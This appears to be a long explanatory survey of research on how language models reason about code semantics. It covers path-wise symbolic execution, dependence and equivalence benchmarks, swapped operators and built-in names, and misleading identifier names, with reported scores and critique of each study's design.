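`double` and `twice` are equivalent. `square` is not equivalent to either, but it returns the same results as they do for 0 and 2, so a test that used only those inputs would not reveal the difference.

### Running a program on unknowns

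Symbolic execution is the classic method for establishing such facts. It runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs and records the path conditions, which the unknowns must satisfy for the run to reach its current point. Suppose x and y are whole numbers, and we want to know whether z always ends up greater than y.

```python
if x > y:
    z = x + 2
else:
    z = x * y
```

At the `if`, both outcomes are possible, so the execution splits in two and follows each branch separately.

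| Branch | Path condition | Value of z | Is z always greater than y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | x > y | x + 2 | Yes, because x alone already exceeds y |
| `else` | x ≤ y | x × y | No: x = 1 and y = 5 give z = 5 |

A solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, normally fills in the last column. Two rows cover every pair of whole numbers, and the row for the failing branch includes an input that a tester can try. The same method shows that `refund()` is unreachable, because no n satisfies its path condition, n > 0 and n < 0.

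The example comes from *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025), which also describes the method's limitations. Each possible number of loop iterations is a separate path, so a loop without a fixed limit produces infinitely many paths. Calls to outside code need a hand-written description of what that code does. Solvers also handle linked lists and similar structures in memory poorly.

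Their tool, AutoExe, still divides a program into paths but replaces the solver with a language model. The model receives each path as a short piece of ordinary code. For the `else` branch, the code assumes x ≤ y and then assigns z, and the model must decide whether z > y always holds. GPT-4 answered that it does not, and gave x = 1 as a counterexample. AutoExe can also treat all the iterations of a loop as one piece, so it always finishes. It lacks the solver's guarantee, however, because the model may misjudge a path. Li and colleagues found that dividing programs into paths improved accuracy, especially for models small enough to run on consumer hardware. This suggests that these models struggle with whole programs partly because they have trouble keeping the paths apart.

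### Dependence within a function

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built the most detailed test of dependence reasoning, *CoRe*. They took 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines from programming contests, 60 each in C/C++, Java and Python, and marked the dependencies with a purpose-built tool and human checkers. They then used the marked functions to generate 12,553 tasks on data dependence, control dependence and information flow. In one type of task, the model must determine whether one element depends on another and, if so, list the chain of steps between them. In the other, it must list everything that a given variable or line depends on, and a single omission or extra item makes the answer wrong.

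Ten models were tested on a subset of 1,584 tasks. The table gives overall results for four of the models, in percent. The first column is an F1 score, which falls when a model misses real dependencies or reports false ones.

| Model | Does a dependency exist? (F1) | Chain fully correct | List of sources fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 84.0 | 50.3 |
| o3 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 42.6 |
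| Claude 3.7 | 82.1 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 43.6 | 14.5 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that models can spot dependencies but have trouble with deeper, multi-step reasoning. At least for the best model, though, the fall in the last column seems to come mostly from a small error rate compounding over longer lists, rather than from a missing ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a perfect list in 76% of control-dependence tasks, 49% of data-dependence tasks and 27% of information-flow tasks, where the lists averaged 4, 7.7 and 17 sources. A model that was independently right about each source 91 to 93% of the time would score about the same, and that rate is close to Gemini's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. This calculation is rough, since it ignores extra items and uses average list lengths.

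### Whole programs, and a coding model against a general one

SemBench uses longer code, with about 15,400 yes-or-no questions on 1,000 C programs of up to 3,756 lines. The correct answers come from compiler analyses. The questions cover data dependence, dominators, statements and loops that never run, whether one function can end up calling another, and whether a variable holds a value the program may still need (liveness). The 16 models include GPT-5 and its coding-optimised version, GPT-5-Codex, so the results allow a direct comparison of the two.

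| Property | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5-Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that never run | 91.2 | 89.1 |
| Data dependence | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| Function can reach another | 76.4 | 97.8 |
| Dominators | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| Loops that never run | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Liveness | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| All questions | 77.6 | 80.4 |

The coding model's three-point lead comes entirely from function reachability. It trails by about a point on average across the other five properties. Following calls between functions is a large part of navigating a project, so training on programming tasks plausibly improved this skill and little else. Across the models, function reachability was also the property most closely correlated with HumanEval and MBPP scores, while overall SemBench accuracy was only weakly related to them.

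The low scores for loops are somewhat suspect. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the older model, got 84.5% of those questions right, about 20 points more than either version of GPT-5. The wording of the questions may be the cause. Some ask whether a loop can be skipped entirely, but the compiler analysis marks a loop as dead only if it can never run. A loop that runs n times can be skipped when n is 0, so a careful reader would answer yes where the answer key has no.

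### Which functions call which

In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which functions call which in real software. Their benchmark, TraceEval, has 10,583 Python, JavaScript and Java programs from more than 1,600 open-source projects. GPT-5.4 added code to each file so that it could run on its own, and a tracer recorded the function calls. Models then had to recover those calls from the source code. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the ten models, with an average F1 of 72.9% on the 2,129 test programs. It found 82% of the calls that occurred, but about a third of the calls it listed did not occur. GPT-5.4 scored 60.0%.

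TraceEval's answer key holds the calls from one run, not all the calls that some input could trigger. In one JavaScript function, the `if` branch handles text paired with a list, and the code after it calls `inherit`. The run supplied text and a list, so `inherit` was never called. Opus listed it, which was wrong for this run but would be correct if the key covered every possible input. So despite its subject, TraceEval partly tests whether a model can follow a single execution, as output prediction does.

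Some errors had nothing to do with reasoning. For example, Opus sometimes listed the name of a class where the tracer recorded only calls to its methods. Fine-tuning on the other 8,454 programs raised the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model (1.5 billion parameters) from 9.5% to 65.1%, just above Claude Sonnet 4.6 without such training. Much of what the small model lacked was probably knowledge of the task's conventions, so the original scores are an imperfect measure of how well models understand call structure.

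### Equivalence, and why tests of it need a workaround

Equivalence is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. For any program P that needs no input, we can write one function that runs P and then returns 0, and another that just returns 0. The two functions are equivalent exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that could decide equivalence for every pair could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

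Undecidability rules out a general procedure for deciding equivalence, but some pairs can still be settled. `double` and `twice` are clearly equivalent, and undecidability is no excuse for a wrong answer about a pair whose status is already proved. Benchmark makers, however, cannot collect arbitrary pairs and compute the answers, so they have to build pairs whose answers they know from the start or use a weaker notion of equivalence.

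*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, in Python, C, x86-64 assembly and CUDA, the language for NVIDIA's graphics processors. The researchers constructed most of the pairs for the benchmark. In C, a compiler removed either code that never has an effect, which leaves an equivalent program, or code that does have an effect, which leaves a non-equivalent one. For CUDA, a compiler restructured the same calculation in different ways. Some Python pairs are labelled equivalent because both programs passed a contest's tests, so a few of those labels may be wrong.

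OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, did best of 17 models, with 78.0% overall. It scored 88.2% on Python programs that differed only in variable names, 68.8% on the C pairs and 59.0% on the CUDA pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most of its CUDA errors were on equivalent pairs. It recognised only 27.5% of those, compared with 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs. A model that judged by resemblance would make these errors, because the inequivalent CUDA pairs came from different calculations, while the equivalent ones could look very different after restructuring. The models are nearly two years old, so the scores are out of date, and the prompt told them to answer only yes or no. The one-sided errors are still a good reason to report results for equivalent and inequivalent pairs separately.

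### Does a written argument constrain the answer?

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) uses a weaker notion of equivalence, in which two patches (sets of changes to a project's code) are equivalent if the project's tests give the same results for both. An agent may read the whole project, including the tests, and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but it cannot run the project's code.

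The method is a template that the agent must fill in before it writes a conclusion. The agent first states what each patch changes and what the tests check. For every test, it then traces the code under each patch and says whether the test passes. If the outcomes differ, it names the test and the lines responsible.

One pair of patches was for a Django bug that gave wrong two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. The first patch formats the year with `format(year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, and the second uses another formatting method on the last two digits. For the year 476, both seem to give 76. Without the template, the agent declared them equivalent. With it, the agent searched for the definition of `format` and found that the name in that file refers to one of Django's own functions, which expects a date, and not to Python's built-in function. The first patch therefore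 crashes.

The main test used 170 pairs of patches, chosen to be hard, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. These percentages correspond to 100 equivalent and 70 inequivalent pairs. Nearly all of the gain was on the equivalent pairs, where the agent went from 78 correct to 93. On the inequivalent pairs it went from 55 to 58, which could easily be chance. Errors on inequivalent pairs matter most to someone using the agent to approve patches, because they let a real difference through, and they made up 12 of the 19 remaining errors.

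In a separate test, the agent compared each of 200 patches, half of them wrong, with the project's accepted repair. The template raised accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 84.5% to 91.5% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet gained almost nothing from the template on questions about existing code, and did slightly worse with it when searching for the faulty lines in 90 Java bugs.

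The evidence shows that the template makes the agent look at more code, as it did in the Django case, but not that the agent's conclusions follow from what it wrote. Ugare and Chandra write that with the template the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but nothing enforces this. They graded only the final answers, and their review of errors includes cases where the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, although the template required the trace. The agent also took 28 steps on average instead of 10, and no comparison gave it as many steps without the template. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) points out that a reference to a file and line shows, by itself, only that the cited location exists.

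One remedy is to produce the argument before seeing the answer, so that it can't be fitted to the answer. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the reasons for a repair from the bug report and the code the agent inspected, without access to the finished patch, and then checks whether the patch carries out that repair.

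A stronger remedy is to have software check the argument itself. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) compared five models' verdicts with their proofs on 200 pairs of small, equivalent programs. In one example, both programs draw a row of pixels and reset the variables x and y between pixels, but the original does so at the end of one pixel and the optimised version at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called them equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that x and y match in the two programs at the start of every loop iteration. On a run with two pixels, x is 0 in the original and 5 in the optimised version when the second iteration starts. The mistake is harmless only because the optimised version resets both variables immediately afterwards.

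Across all the pairs, the models' informal verdicts were right 90.6% of the time, but a checker accepted only 56.4% of their formal proofs. GPT-6.1 Sol got every verdict and 94% of the proofs right, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B got 97% of the verdicts and 40% of the proofs right.

The gap overstates how often the reasoning was bad. The 90.6% may make the models look better than they are, because every pair in the set was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. Many proofs also failed because of notation. Of Opus 5.5's 200 first attempts, 58 were malformed, and the checker's feedback raised its acceptance rate from 54.5% to 97.5%. Across all five models, feedback raised acceptance to about 80%. The remaining gap is still a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own argument. When Wang and colleagues showed the models single claims from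 their own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted.

### Knowledge, bookkeeping and inference

A model can give a wrong answer about all runs of a program for several reasons, which call for different remedies. It may not know what a construct or library function does. It may know every rule involved but lose track over many lines and branches. Or it may have all the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. Ugare and Chandra found all three kinds of error in Opus 4.5's work on real patches. When a library's source was missing, the agent guessed what a function did from its name. In other cases it left a path untraced, or found a real difference between two patches but wrongly concluded that it would not affect the test results.

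A hint can show whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge. In *EquiBench*, o3-mini correctly judged a pair of CUDA programs equivalent. Li and colleagues then introduced a bug by removing one of the commands that make parallel threads wait for each other, and o3-mini still called the programs equivalent. After a hint that such commands were missing, it changed its answer and correctly explained how the threads would interfere. It evidently knew what the commands do but had not applied that knowledge unprompted. Roy and colleagues found that library definitions in the prompt helped little, which also suggests that missing knowledge was not the main problem.

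Bookkeeping errors should grow with the amount of code and the number of paths through it. In *CoRe*, models' rate of correct chains was 9 to 16 percentage points lower for functions of 81 to 100 lines than for functions of 21 to 40 lines. It was 24 to 45 points lower for functions with many conditions than for those with few. Removing everything but the relevant function from the prompt improved results by at most 5.7 points. Branches seem to cause these models more trouble than length does, which is consistent with AutoExe's gains from giving models one path at a time.

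Some failures occur even when the code is short and the model has the knowledge it needs. In this loop, `previous` takes the value that the line below it assigned in the iteration before.

```python
for price in prices:
    previous = latest
    latest = price
```

So the second line depends on the third. When a dependency ran backwards through the text like this, accuracy on *CoRe*'s yes-or-no questions fell by up to 49.5 points, with the largest drop for Claude 3.7. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards reading from left to right. Code usually defines a value above the place that uses it, so a model that relied on this order would usually be right but would get backward dependencies in loops wrong.

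## Following rules that contradict familiar usage

Redefining a familiar symbol shows whether a reader applies the rules or relies on habit, because the text looks the same but means something else. Suppose a language swaps the meanings of + and −, and a program contains these lines.

```c
n = 7;
n = n - 2;
```

The minus sign now adds, so n ends at 9. Anyone who reads it in the usual way gets 5.

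Milder versions of this occur in real software. Many languages allow operator overloading, which lets programmers define what an operator (a symbol such as + or <) does to their own types of value. Thimmaiah and colleagues illustrate it with a Python class whose addition method subtracts, so that `X(10) + X(3)` holds the value 7. Names can also change meaning. In the Django bug described above, the agent went wrong because `format` in that file was Django's own function, not Python's.

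### Swapped function names in Python

Python's built-in functions include `len`, which returns an object's length, and `print`, which displays an object. Both are ordinary names, so a program can reassign them.

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` returns the length of its argument and `len` displays its argument, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` and then stop with an error, because `print` would try to measure the `None` that `len` returns.

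*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) turned this trick into a test. The researchers took 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub projects. Each function had a written description and used at least two built-in functions. Before each one, they added a line that swapped two of the built-ins, which made the original body wrong. They then made a correct version of the body by exchanging the two names to match. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each body as a continuation, and counted the model as correct if it assigned the correct body the higher probability.

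No model got a single item right. The models tested were several generations of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its Codex models for code, Salesforce's CodeGen, Meta's OPT and Google's FLAN-T5. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred the wrong body more strongly. The CodeGen models changed little with size, and those with extra training on Python alone did worse than the multi-language models they came from. Codex seemed to improve with size, but that family had only two models. When the researchers swapped functions that are not built into Python, the first GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong version, but less strongly. This is what one would expect if the preference came from how often a name appears in its usual role.

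The chat models' probabilities were not available, so the researchers showed each model both programs and asked it to reply with only the number of the one more likely to be correct. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models from Anthropic were right 10 to 18% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the models were consistently choosing the familiar version.

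The design made the test harder in two ways that have little to do with understanding Python. First, the wrong bodies were copied unchanged from public projects with at least 100 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity), so some were probably in the models' training data word for word. Second, neither procedure let a model work anything out before it answered. In a chat with the researchers, GPT-4 first completed `print_len` in the usual, wrong way. Asked what the first line did, it explained the swap correctly. Asked whether its own code was right, it changed the body to `len(x)`, and after one more question it reached `len(print(x))`. The paper lists this exchange as a failure, although GPT-4 reached the right answer after three questions, without being corrected. ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) also explained the swap correctly, but it still gave the wrong program after the researchers had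 pointed out its mistakes several times.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on models from 2025 or 2026, although it costs little to run and the models originally tested are now very old.

### Redefinition and model size

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the format of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes another redefinition task from the competition. The prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to choose whether the first digit of π is 4 or 3. The smallest model in every family did better than chance, but in more than half of the families, including those of Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest models tested, the largest did no better than chance. The task's designer had expected this, reasoning that larger models learn the standard meanings more confidently and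 so have more trouble setting them aside.

The same happens with physical constants. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) assigned new values to well-known constants and units of measure and asked models questions that depended on the new values. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Prompt wording and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped the models from going back to the values they had memorised.

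However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the prize's eleven tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on every task either followed this U-shape or stayed flat. With written reasoning steps as well, accuracy on many tasks rose steadily with size. A larger model is more strongly biased toward the usual meaning of π, but it is also better at following an instruction to ignore that meaning. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model's size and on how much help the prompt gives.

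### A small language with its rules in the prompt

The most thorough test of this kind is PLSemanticsBench (Thimmaiah and colleagues, ICML 2026). Its programs use a small C-like language with integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if`, `while` and a few commands for leaving loops. Each prompt contains a program and a complete formal definition of what each construct does, so a model doesn't need to know the language beforehand.

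The definition comes in two notations. One of them, small-step operational semantics, has 78 rules, each for one elementary step. Addition takes three rules, one to evaluate the left side, one to evaluate the right side, and one to add the two numbers.

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2, \sigma, \chi\rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The part below the line is a step that is allowed when the condition above the line holds. The + below the line is the symbol in the program, and the + above it is ordinary arithmetic. σ records what each variable holds, and χ records which loops are running. The second notation, the K framework, has 36 larger rules, and a single rule covers addition.

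Thimmaiah and colleagues then changed the rules in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of operators in pairs: + with −, * with /, < with >, <= with >=, == with !=, and "and" with "or". The rule for a minus sign, for example, now specifies addition. The second replaces every operator and keyword with a character from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that will be rare in models' training data, but keeps the original meanings.

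One of the benchmark's programs adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8. Its variables start at 0, and this is its main part, after the declarations.

```c
l = 3;
r = 8;
i = l;
while (i <= r) {
    if ((i % 2) == 0) { sum = (sum + i); } else { };
    i = (i + 1);
};
```

Under the usual rules, `sum` ends at 18 and `i` at 9. Under the swapped rules, `<=` means "at least". Since 3 is not at least 8, the loop never starts, leaving `sum` at 0 and `i` at 3. The swap makes this run much shorter, as it will for most loops that count up to a limit. So extra steps can't explain why models fail on such programs, but short runs may partly explain a high score under the swap. With the new symbols, the program still computes 18.

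There are three tasks:

- In the first, the model gives the final value of every variable.
- In the second, it receives one statement and the current values, and lists the rules that apply, in order.
- In the third, it writes out the full trace, with every rule and the values after each step.

An answer counts only if it is entirely correct. The programs come in three collections of about 165 each. People adapted the first (median 19 lines) from programming exercises and replaced the meaningful variable names with random strings. A language model translated the second (median 106 lines) from contest solutions. A fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, produced the third (median 794 lines, with deeply nested loops).

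A model could fail because it cannot read the notation. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested addition in unusual number bases, addressed a similar concern by checking separately that models could count in each base. Thimmaiah and colleagues had models match single rules to plain descriptions, with five options per question. Most models scored close to 100%, including under the swapped rules. Two of the weaker models scored lowest, reaching at most 80 to 90% with the small-step rules.

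### How far the scores fell

The table shows how often, in percent, models gave the right final values for the human-written programs. The first three score columns use the small-step rules.

| Model | Usual meanings | Operators swapped | New symbols | Operators swapped, K rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 41 |
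| QwQ-32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 | 21 |
| GPT-4o mini, writing out its steps | 65 | 3 | 27 | 2 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 98% to 7% when the operators swapped meanings, but only to 86% with symbols it had hardly ever seen. The same swap lowered GPT-5-mini from 100% to 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro by one point. Writing out steps did not help models without built-in reasoning handle the swap. It raised Meta's Llama 3.3 from 25% to 77% under the usual rules, but under the swap the model scored 2% with the steps and 5% without them.

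The strangest result is in the last column, where QwQ-32B's score rose from 7% to 71% under the same swap when the rules were in K notation. A K rule states the whole operation in one line, which may make the exchange easier to notice, but o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, so this can't be the full explanation. Thimmaiah and colleagues report that scores varied by at most about 5 points between runs, too little to explain the jump.

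Longer programs were much harder for every model, even before any change to the rules. These are the scores with the small-step rules.

| Model | Programs | Usual meanings | Operators swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Translated | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Machine-generated | 69 | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Translated | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| GPT-5-mini | Machine-generated | 55 | 17 | 23 |
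| QwQ-32B | Translated | 82 | 4 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | Machine-generated | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 69% to 39% under the swap. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if any variable is wrong. On average, Gemini still got 71% of the variables right in each machine-generated program under the swap, compared with 95% under the usual rules. New symbols also lowered its score by 22 points on these programs, though they had almost no effect on the shorter ones. The new symbols double the length of these programs, to a median of about 19,000 tokens, which probably makes them hard to follow.

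In the second task, choosing rules, the swap hurt performance less. With the small-step rules, QwQ-32B fell from 49% to 44% and GPT-5-mini rose from 80% to 81%. o3-mini fell the most, from 93% to 65% with the K rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that old associations dominate here too, but the task may be a weak test of that. A model can find the rule for `n - 2` by looking for the one that mentions a minus sign, without noticing that the sign now means addition. The old meanings can mislead it only on comparisons and logical operators, where the choice of rule depends on whether the result is true.

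Only four of the eleven models ever produced a correct full trace, and the best score was Gemini's 35%, on the short human-written programs. These scores are less damning than they look because errors accumulate over a trace. A model that got each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step trace without error only 36% of the time, and most of these traces are longer, since a single statement can take several rules. With the small-step rules, the swap hardly changed the two best models' scores: Gemini went from 32% to 35%, and GPT-5-mini from 17% to 15%. Their trouble was keeping a long, exact record of each step. Gemini also gave correct final values for 99% of the same programs, so it evidently does not need a perfect rule-by-rule record to get the answer.

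### Why swapped operators do more harm than new symbols

A model has to look up the rule for an unknown symbol, because it learned no other meaning for it in training. When a familiar symbol such as the plus sign is redefined, the model has to override a very strong expectation every time the symbol appears, and one lapse is enough to make the final values wrong. Swapped operators also look like normal code, whereas an unfamiliar alphabet is a reminder on every line that the usual rules may not apply.

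A second reason is that the scores for new symbols look better than they should, because new symbols leave each program's behaviour unchanged. A model that works out that a program adds up even numbers can calculate 18 without following the rules one by one, and some of these exercises, which come from public collections such as HumanEval and LeetCode, may be in its training data. Under the swap, the same shortcut gives a wrong answer. Pattern recognition may therefore account for a good deal of the 86% that QwQ-32B scored with new symbols, and the swap is the stricter test.

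Token length is not a good explanation, at least for short programs. Rare characters often take several tokens each, so Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with unfamiliar symbols that take only one. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 8.4% to 7.0%, and from 21.8% to 19.3% when it wrote out its steps. They tested only this model, which is a weak one.

The benchmark results do not include how often a wrong answer matched the one the usual rules would give. The argument that models apply the usual rules out of habit therefore depends on the size of the gap between the two conditions, which is hard to explain otherwise for a model like QwQ-32B.

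### From these failures to "no understanding"

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude from such results that current models often rely on learned associations instead of the rules they are given. Miceli-Barone and colleagues are less cautious and write that language models lack a deep, abstract understanding of what they manipulate, which comes close to saying that the models don't understand code at all. The argument for that stronger claim has four steps.

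1. Anyone who understands a language's rules applies them, whatever the symbols usually mean.
2. When the rules contradict familiar usage, language models answer as if the familiar usage still held.
3. So the models are reproducing associations and not applying rules.
4. They must be doing the same with ordinary code, so their success there is not understanding either.

The first step may set too high a standard, since people also have trouble suppressing habits. In the Stroop effect, people hesitate and make mistakes when they have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, although they understand the task. How often programmers would make mistakes with swapped operators is unknown, because neither study tested them. The nearest comparison is in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), which rewrote familiar puzzles so that they kept most of their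 wording but needed a different method. In one, people working together became people walking together, so the total no longer depended on how many there were. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22%, and about half of the models' errors came from using the old method. People found the new versions easier. So habit seems to mislead models more than people, although word puzzles are quite different from swapped operators. I also expect a patient programmer with pencil and paper to do far better than 3%.

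The second step holds for most, but not all, of the models in these studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules on 97 to 98% of the short programs, so the failure is not inherent to language models. The models are also old. The identifier-swap experiments covered models from 2023 and earlier, and the newest model in PLSemanticsBench is GPT-5-mini, from August 2025. More recently, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, found that open-weight coding models did especially poorly under the same two changes, even when they only had to judge whether a program would run without an error. It is unclear whether the second step holds for the strongest models of late 2026.

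A model's default behaviour can also differ from what it is able to do. QwQ-32B followed swapped operators on 71% of the programs with one notation but almost never with the other. GPT-4 found the correct body of `print_len` once someone asked about it. But more reasoning does not always help. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition of a software term that at least one model without reasoning rejected. The reasoning models apparently knew the terms so well that they filled in what the definition had left out. These are selected cases, so they don't show that reasoning hurts overall.

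The third step has a different problem, because a model can ignore supplied rules and still have a complete command of the usual ones. A Python interpreter ignores new rules pasted into a comment, yet it executes Python perfectly. A low score on PLSemanticsBench therefore shows that a model is inflexible, which is a weaker criticism than saying it doesn't understand the language. The identifier swap is different because it redefines names with an ordinary Python assignment, which every Python interpreter handles correctly. A model that ignores the assignment has misinterpreted Python. The identifier swap study, though older and simpler, is in this respect the better test of whether a model understands the language, which makes the lack of a rerun more regrettable.

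Even if the first three steps held, the fourth would not follow. How a model handles code in which the plus sign subtracts is poor evidence of how it handles ordinary code, which needs its own tests, such as the changed inputs and rewritten programs that barely affected Gemini 3 Pro.

In practice, though, a model's default behaviour matters most, because programmers don't warn it about every redefinition in a project, and the new definition is often in a file the model has not opened. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested whether a model's own uncertainty could give a warning in such cases, using questions in plain language with DeepSeek V4 Flash. It measured the probability that a wrong answer looks less certain than a right one, where 0.5 is chance level. For common words with a new meaning, uncertainty hardly helped to identify wrong answers. The probability was 0.56 when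 the researchers compared repeated answers and 0.46 when they used the model's stated confidence. Uncertainty worked fairly well once the prompt included a drafted definition, which raised the figures for the whole set of questions from about 0.62 to between 0.79 and 0.87.

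## Identifier names as labels and as hints

Renaming identifiers changes a program's text but not its behavior, whereas swapping the meanings of + and − changes its behavior while the text still looks familiar. Renaming therefore tests whether a model can separate the two functions of a name. The language treats a name as an arbitrary label that refers to the same thing each time it occurs, so `floor` could as well be `x7`. The name also describes the value to a reader, usually accurately, because programmers choose names to tell other people what a value is for.

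### When renaming is safe

Consistent renaming changes a name everywhere it refers to one binding, such as the parameter `floor` in `cheapest_at_least`, and nowhere else. A plain find-and-replace can change too much, because another function may have its own `floor` or an error message may contain the word. The new name also must not conflict with one already in use. Here someone has renamed `i` to `prices`, which is already the name of the list.

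```python
def cheapest_at_least(prices, floor):
    prices = bisect_left(prices, floor)
    return prices[prices]
```

The second line now replaces the list with a position, and the third tries to index into that number, so Python raises a TypeError.

Even a careful renaming can change behaviour if something outside the function depends on how the name is spelled. Callers can pass values by name as keyword arguments, as in `cheapest_at_least(prices=stock, floor=4)`. If that call is in someone else's project, renaming `floor` to `minimum` breaks it. Programs can also use reflection to look up their own parts by name while they run. Renaming the function doesn't change the string in `getattr(shop, "cheapest_at_least")`, so the lookup no longer finds it. Serialised fields are saved together with their names, as in `{"floor": 4}`. After the renaming, the new version looks for `minimum` in files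 that the old version wrote, and doesn't find it.

Renaming experiments have to avoid these cases, because a model could be right to change its answer in them. For their Face/Off test framework, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) rename only the identifiers that a piece of code itself defines, then check that the code's syntax tree, which represents its structure, is identical apart from the names.

### One function under three sets of names

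These are two consistent renamings of `cheapest_at_least`.

```python
def func0(var0, var1):
    var2 = bisect_left(var0, var1)
    return var0[var2]

def highest_below(prices, ceiling):
    i = bisect_left(prices, ceiling)
    return prices[i]
```

Given [3, 5, 9] and 4, all three versions return 5. The original name suggests that answer. The anonymous version removes this hint, although `bisect_left` is still a clue because it is a library function and keeps its name. The name in the last version wrongly suggests 3, the highest price below 4. A model that used names only as labels would do equally well on all three versions. A model that relied on what the names describe would do worse on the second and would tend to answer 3 on the third.

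### False names do more damage than missing ones

Face/Off compares code under four sets of names: the originals, words of similar meaning, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and names from an unrelated function picked at random. Models had to judge whether a description fits a piece of code, find the code that fits a description, summarise code in one sentence, and finish a half-written function. The large models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, none newer than mid-2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

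For the last task, a model received the opening lines of a solution to a HumanEval exercise, without the English description, and wrote the rest. The table shows the percentage of completed functions that passed the exercise's tests.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Unrelated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
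| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |

Placeholders lowered the models' scores by at most about four points, while unrelated names lowered them by 11 to 29. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders, though a difference of three points is at most five of HumanEval's 164 exercises. Oddly, all four models did worse with names of similar meaning than with placeholders. Shen and colleagues suspect that near-synonyms bring associations of their own, but they did not test this.

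In one of their examples, the opening line computes the mean of a list, as the first step towards the mean absolute deviation. GPT-3.5 Turbo finished the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the names came from a function called `even_odd_count`, it did not use the mean. Instead, it counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference between the two counts.

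It is debatable whether that was a mistake. The function was unfinished and had no description, so its name was the clearest sign of what the author wanted. A programmer finishing `even_odd_count` might well have counted even and odd numbers too. However, the functions' opening lines must have contained enough information to finish most of them, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 89% correctly with placeholder names. HumanEval has been public since 2021, though, so the model may have recognised some of the exercises.

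A second experiment has less of this ambiguity, because the function is already written. The model receives a function and two descriptions, one of that function and one of the function that supplied the misleading names, and picks the one that fits. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names, 99% with placeholders and 76% with misleading names. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 99%, 99% and 79%. Placeholders did not lower either model's accuracy, but misleading names reversed between a fifth and a quarter of their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 52%, about the level of chance.

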